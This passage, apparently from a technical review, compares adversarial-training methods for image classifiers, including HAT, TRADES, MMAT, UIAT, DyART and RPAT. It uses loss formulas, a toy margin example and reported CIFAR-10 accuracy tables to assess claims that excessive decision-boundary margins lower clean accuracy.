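$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)+\gamma\,L\big(f_\theta(x+2\delta),\tilde y\big)$$

The weight γ sets how strongly the helper examples limit the margin. At a training radius of 8/255, a helper example can differ from the original image by up to 16/255. Many of these images probably still look like the original class to people, so HAT by design trains the model on some wrong labels outside the radius it defends.

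The formula doesn't guarantee that the helpers are wrongly labelled, although Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe them that way. The attack targets the network being trained, so the ordinary network may still classify x + δ as a frog. The helper's label is then "frog", and the third term pushes the boundary outwards instead of holding it back.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose images lie along a line, with positions in grey levels. A training image of a frog is at 0, and the network predicts "frog" for everything to the left of a boundary b. At position x, its probability of "frog" is

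$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b-x)}}$$

With a radius of 8, the attack moves the frog to 8. For simplicity, we use cross-entropy for the attacked image instead of the KL term and ignore the clean loss, which is negligible here. The loss on the attacked frog is then log(1 + e^(8 − b)), which keeps falling as the boundary b moves outward. If the training set contains no deer nearby, training keeps increasing b, and the boundary eventually passes a test image of a deer at 14.

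HAT places a helper labeled "deer" at 16. The helper's loss, γ log(1 + e^(b − 16)), rises as the boundary b approaches and passes 16. The table shows where the sum of the two losses is lowest.

| Helper weight γ | Boundary b | Prediction for the deer at 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no limit | frog |
| 0.01 | 14.4 | frog |
| 0.1 | 13.2 | deer |
| 0.25 | 12.7 | deer |
| 1 | 12.0 | deer |

The frog attacked at radius 8 stays on the correct side in every row, so the higher weights recover the deer without losing robustness at the training radius. They do remove robustness to larger attacks, since the frog would eventually withstand an attack of 13 without the helper but doesn't with γ = 1.

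HAT can't make the model classify a deer at 7 correctly, because any boundary that classifies the attacked frog correctly misclassifies that deer. The helper can only recover accuracy lost because the boundary is farther out than the radius requires, not accuracy lost because the radius itself is too large.

### HAT and TRADES at four radii

In *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (2023), Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with HAT and TRADES at several radii. Moosavi-Dezfooli also co-designed HAT, so the comparison is not fully independent, but its main purpose was to test a newer method. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then under AutoAttack at the radius in the first column.

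| Radius | TRADES | HAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 82.45 / 48.88 | 84.86 / 48.85 |
| 10/255 | 82.28 / 38.55 | 81.94 / 40.12 |
| 12/255 | 79.37 / 31.84 | 79.43 / 33.28 |
| 16/255 | 74.89 / 18.70 | 74.45 / 19.42 |

At 8/255, HAT gains 2.4 points of clean accuracy at the same robustness. At the larger radii, clean accuracy is about the same as with TRADES, and robust accuracy is 0.7 to 1.6 points higher. A lower β might trade that extra robustness for clean accuracy, but these results don't show that HAT prevents the growing loss of clean accuracy at large radii.

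The TRADES clean accuracies at 8/255 and 10/255 are also suspiciously close, differing by only 0.2 points. An increase of 2/255 usually lowers clean accuracy by much more, so the two runs may have used different settings.

The clean-accuracy gain is larger on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, where HAT reaches 58.73% and TRADES 54.36%. HAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is also slightly higher (23.34% against 23.14%). On SVHN, HAT gains 1.4 points of clean accuracy but loses 0.6 points of robust accuracy.

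A smaller radius or a smaller β might achieve much the same as HAT. In the N-FGSM results of Dong and colleagues, clean accuracy falls from 84.66% at 6/255 to 80.29% at 8/255. That is about 2.2 points per 1/255, roughly what HAT adds to TRADES at 8/255. The comparison lacks a baseline of TRADES trained at 7/255 and tested at 8/255.

With a WideResNet-28-10 and a million generated training images, HAT raises clean accuracy from 85.97% to 88.16% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.73% to 60.97%. Pang and colleagues gained almost as much clean accuracy from the same baseline just by halving β in TRADES. Retuning TRADES could therefore provide most of HAT's clean-accuracy gain in this setting.

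HAT also takes longer to train. On a ResNet-18, each epoch took 4.02 minutes, compared with 2.57 for TRADES and 0.35 for ordinary training. On a WideResNet-28-10, HAT took only 19% longer than TRADES.

### Moderate-margin training

In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) also try to limit excess margins, but they change the radius instead of adding helper images. Like the designers of friendly training, they attribute part of the accuracy loss at larger radii to attacked images that land among other classes, especially when the original images are near the decision boundary.

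Their method, Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training (MMAT), starts with a separate network trained at 8/255. It estimates the margin of each correctly classified image with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and steps towards it. It then sorts the images into three groups:

- The 40% closest to the boundary all get a radius equal to the largest margin in the group.
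- The next 30% get the group's average margin.
- The furthest 30% get the group's smallest margin.

MMAT leaves misclassified images unperturbed. To save time, the main experiments use the network's highest logit instead of the margin, with radii of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255. If the groups keep the same proportions, the average radius for correctly classified images is 9.5/255, larger than the usual 8/255, so MMAT redistributes the perturbation across images more than it weakens the attack.

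MMAT also uses a teacher network trained at 6/255. It penalises the squared difference between the two networks' logits on clean images, which keeps the new network's boundary closer to that of the less robust but more accurate teacher.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255. LBGAT guides adversarial training with the logits of a network trained on clean images.

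| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 83.50 | 47.67 |
| TRADES | 81.57 | 48.33 |
| LBGAT | 85.28 | 47.29 |
| HAT | 85.95 | 47.28 |
| MMAT | 85.32 | 48.49 |

MMAT has higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD training and TRADES, although its lead over TRADES under AutoAttack is only 0.16 points. HAT's clean accuracy is 4.4 points higher than that of TRADES, a larger gain than in the previous comparison, but its robust accuracy is one point lower. All the robust accuracies may be slightly too high, because Liang and colleagues used the test set to choose each model's best checkpoint.

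Changing the radius of the group closest to the boundary had little effect, which suggests that large radii there did not cause most of the accuracy loss. Clean accuracy was 85.15% with a radius of 3/255 for that group, 85.32% with 5/255 and 84.77% with 7/255, while accuracy under PGD rose by only half a point over the whole range. Moving more images into the small-radius group had a much larger effect, with the usual trade-off. Clean accuracy rose from 85.32% to 87.71%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 55.58% to 52.13%.

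### Margin size and clean accuracy

Liang and colleagues also estimated the margins of 10,000 training images under each model. TRADES produced the fewest small margins and the most large ones. Its clean accuracy was almost the lowest in the study, which fits the excess-margin claim.

But MMAT produced fewer small margins and more large ones than PGD training, and its clean accuracy was still 1.8 points higher. Larger margins therefore don't always reduce clean accuracy. The claim about particular directions could still hold, because DeepFool estimates the distance to the nearest boundary, which can grow while excess margins in other directions shrink.

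Even a clear improvement from HAT wouldn't prove that excess margins cause the loss, because HAT also takes its helper labels from an ordinary network, and these carry information about how a more accurate model divides the space between classes. LBGAT also learns from an ordinary network but has no helper images beyond the radius. In the table above, it has the same robustness as HAT and only 0.7 points less clean accuracy. Guidance from the ordinary network could therefore explain most of HAT's gain.

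An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the helper images but giving each one a random wrong label. If excess margin is the main problem, these helpers should still keep the margin from growing too large and recover much of the accuracy. If what the ordinary network has learned matters more, most of the accuracy gain should disappear.

### Inverse adversarial examples and other helpers

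The term "helper" is also used in research on robust overfitting, in which robustness declines late in training. There it refers to extra images that are by-products of the attack, lie near the decision boundary and keep their true label. Training on these images pushes the boundary away from the original image, whereas training on a wrongly labelled HAT helper pushes it back toward the original.

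Dong and colleagues use images further from the decision boundary. These *inverse* adversarial examples are altered to make the network more confident in the right class. PGD can create them by taking steps that lower the loss instead of raising it, within a radius of 4/255. The table compares the three kinds of extra image.

| Extra image | Position | What the network learns from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
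| HAT helper | up to twice the training radius from the original | usually a wrong class, so the boundary stays closer |
| Boundary helper | near the decision boundary | the true class, so the boundary moves away |
| Inverse adversarial example | further inside its own class | a confident prediction for the attacked image to match |

The inverse examples address a weakness of TRADES. If the network mistakes a clean frog for a deer, TRADES still trains the attacked frog to match that wrong prediction. Dong and colleagues replace the clean prediction with one from an inverse example, which is more likely to be correct. Their loss is

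$$L\big(f_\theta(\hat x),y\big)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,f_\theta(\hat x)\big)$$

where x̂ is the attacked image and p is a running average of the network's predictions for its inverse example. On CIFAR-10, λ is 3.5. The attack is ordinary PGD at the full radius, so nothing in the loss directly limits the margin.

Creating a separate inverse example for every image would nearly double the computation needed for the attack. The main version, UIAT, keeps one shared perturbation for each class and updates it with a single gradient step per batch. This makes it faster than TRADES, at 2.20 minutes per epoch on ResNet-18. The shared perturbation alone raised clean accuracy from 83.97% to 85.19% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 47.63%. Adding the running average and a term that compares internal features brought clean accuracy to 85.01% and AutoAttack accuracy to 49.11%.

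UIAT has slightly higher clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy than HAT at 8/255, and it's more robust at larger radii. At 16/255, it has 74.29% clean accuracy and 21.82% under AutoAttack, compared with 74.45% and 19.42% for HAT.

When Dong and colleagues tested a UIAT model at many radii, it was more robust than TRADES up to 8/255 and less robust beyond that. We would expect this if TRADES had given up clean accuracy for margins larger than a defender at 8/255 needs. But UIAT doesn't use helper examples to limit the margin, so this result doesn't show that HAT's mechanism is necessary.

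Inverse examples also improve some single-step methods. Adding them to N-FGSM at 8/255 raised clean accuracy from 80.29% to 81.85% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.24% to 49.84%. But they don't prevent catastrophic overfitting. At 10/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0.00% robust accuracy both with and without them, and clean accuracy was higher with them, at 88.29%.

### How the boundary moves during training

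The excess-margin claim is about where the decision boundary ends up after training. Xu, Sun and colleagues measured how each training step moves the boundary relative to individual images (*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, 2023).

Let φ be the logit margin (the right class's lead in score), which is zero on the decision boundary. Let x̂ now stand for the boundary point closest to an image, and R for the distance between them. If a small training step changes the weights by Δθ, the L-infinity margin changes by approximately

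$$\Delta R\;\approx\;\frac{\nabla_\theta\varphi(\hat x,\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta}{\|\nabla_x\varphi(\hat x,\theta)\|_1}$$

The numerator is how much the step raises φ at the old boundary point, and the denominator is the steepest rate at which φ changes with L-infinity distance there. If the step raises φ by 0.02 and φ can fall by 0.1 per grey level, the boundary moves back by 0.2 grey levels.

Xu and colleagues applied one step of PGD training at 8/255 to two partly trained ResNet-18 networks. The first had 85% clean accuracy and no robustness, and the second had 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under PGD attack. They measured how the step affected the correctly classified images in the batch with margins below 8/255, which most need a larger margin. The step moved the decision boundary closer to 28.8% of these images in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the network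 was training on these images.

Adversarial training can therefore leave some margins unnecessarily large while shrinking others that are already too small. But the experiment covers only one step on each network, so it doesn't show whether the shrunken margins recover later in training.

### Training directly on the margin

To reduce this conflict, Xu and colleagues designed DyART, which trains on the margins themselves. It adds a penalty to the clean loss for each correctly classified image with margin R:

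$$h(R)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R} & R<r_0\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The method pushes harder on smaller margins and does not push on margins beyond the cutoff r₀. Computing exact margins for every image would be too slow, so it uses a smoothed boundary that always lies slightly closer to the image than the real one.

On CIFAR-10, DyART's cutoff is 16/255, the furthest distance at which HAT would place a helper when training at 8/255. DyART likewise does not directly reward increasing margins beyond that distance. The cutoff may matter more than the priority DyART gives to small margins. With α = 3 and margins on the 0-to-1 scale, the push on an image at the boundary is only about 1.2 times as strong as the push on an image just inside the cutoff, ignoring differences in the slope of φ.

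Most margins in the non-robust network were below 4/255. With DyART, 15.3% of those margins shrank in one step, down from 29.2%. The table shows, in percentages, how fully trained WideResNet-28-10 models performed on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
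| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

DyART's robust accuracy is about one point lower than that of TRADES at 12/255 and 16/255, but its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher, again as expected from the excess-margin claim. Compared with PGD training, DyART loses almost no clean accuracy and has 4.7 points higher robust accuracy at 16/255, so more test images have margins above 16/255. As with MMAT, which images gain margin seems to matter more than the overall size of the margins.

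With additional generated training images, a DyART model of the same size reached 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Those images probably account for much of the increase in both.

### Whether networks learn the hardest images too well

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* argues that when attacked images still fool a robust network, adversarial training has learned them too well. Many methods instead treat these images as not learned well enough. In the paper's account, the network learns to ignore the perturbation so completely that it can't use the perturbation to place the decision boundary, which ends up too close to these images.

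The evidence comes from ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The researchers perturbed each test image by up to 8/255 and measured the mean squared change in the network's logits. They then compared the images that the network still classified correctly with the ones it got wrong:

- In an ordinary network under random noise, the logits changed more for the images it got wrong.
- In a network trained on random noise, the same was true, but the difference was smaller.
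- In a PGD-trained network under a PGD attack, the logits changed *less* for the images it got wrong.

Sorting images by outcome could produce the last result without any excessive learning, because a wrong answer does not require a large change in the logits. A tiny shift can change the predicted class when the top two logits are almost equal, while an image with a large lead can stay correctly classified after a much larger shift. The failures also include images that the network misclassified before the attack. In the same study, a PGD-trained ResNet-18 has 82.92% clean accuracy and 50.61% accuracy under PGD, so about a third of its failures under attack were probably misclassified beforehand.

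The comparison also changes both the training method and the type of perturbation. Testing the PGD-trained network under random noise would help show which of the two reverses the result. Matching images by their clean logit margin would be even more informative, because it would show whether failures change less than successes that started equally close to the boundary.

The proposed remedy, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), makes the logits change steadily between the clean image and the attacked one. If z(x) is the list of logits, x′ the attacked image and x̃ a point a fraction α of the way from x to x′, RPAT adds a penalty on the mean squared difference between

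$$\frac{z(\tilde x)-z(x)}{\alpha}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{z(x')-z(\tilde x)}{1-\alpha}$$

The default is α = 0.5. If the "frog" score is 6 for the clean image and 2 for the attacked one, the penalty is lowest when the score at the midpoint is 4. Like the smoothness term in Robust Alignment, the penalty discourages curvature but allows the score to change steadily.

The table gives results for adding RPAT to four methods, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All values are percentages.

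| Method | Clean, without → with RPAT | AutoAttack, without → with RPAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 82.92 → 83.20 | 46.74 → 48.00 |
| TRADES | 79.67 → 80.02 | 47.62 → 47.47 |
| MART | 77.93 → 75.44 | 46.70 → 47.03 |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42 → 84.12 | 47.72 → 48.98 |

RPAT improves both clean and robust accuracy for PGD training and Consistency-AT, whereas a smaller radius would normally improve only clean accuracy. Adding RPAT to ReBAT, the stronger weight-averaging method, raised a WideResNet-34-10's clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.78% to 54.97%.

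These gains support smoother logits more than the claim about over-learning. RPAT applies its penalty to every image, including those the network classifies correctly under attack, and a smoother network could generalise better whatever caused the original loss. The results for MART don't clearly favour the over-learning account either. MART gives extra weight to misclassified images, so over-learning should harm it most and RPAT should help it most. But RPAT lowered MART's clean accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. It raised it by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, but Consistency-AT gained more on both.
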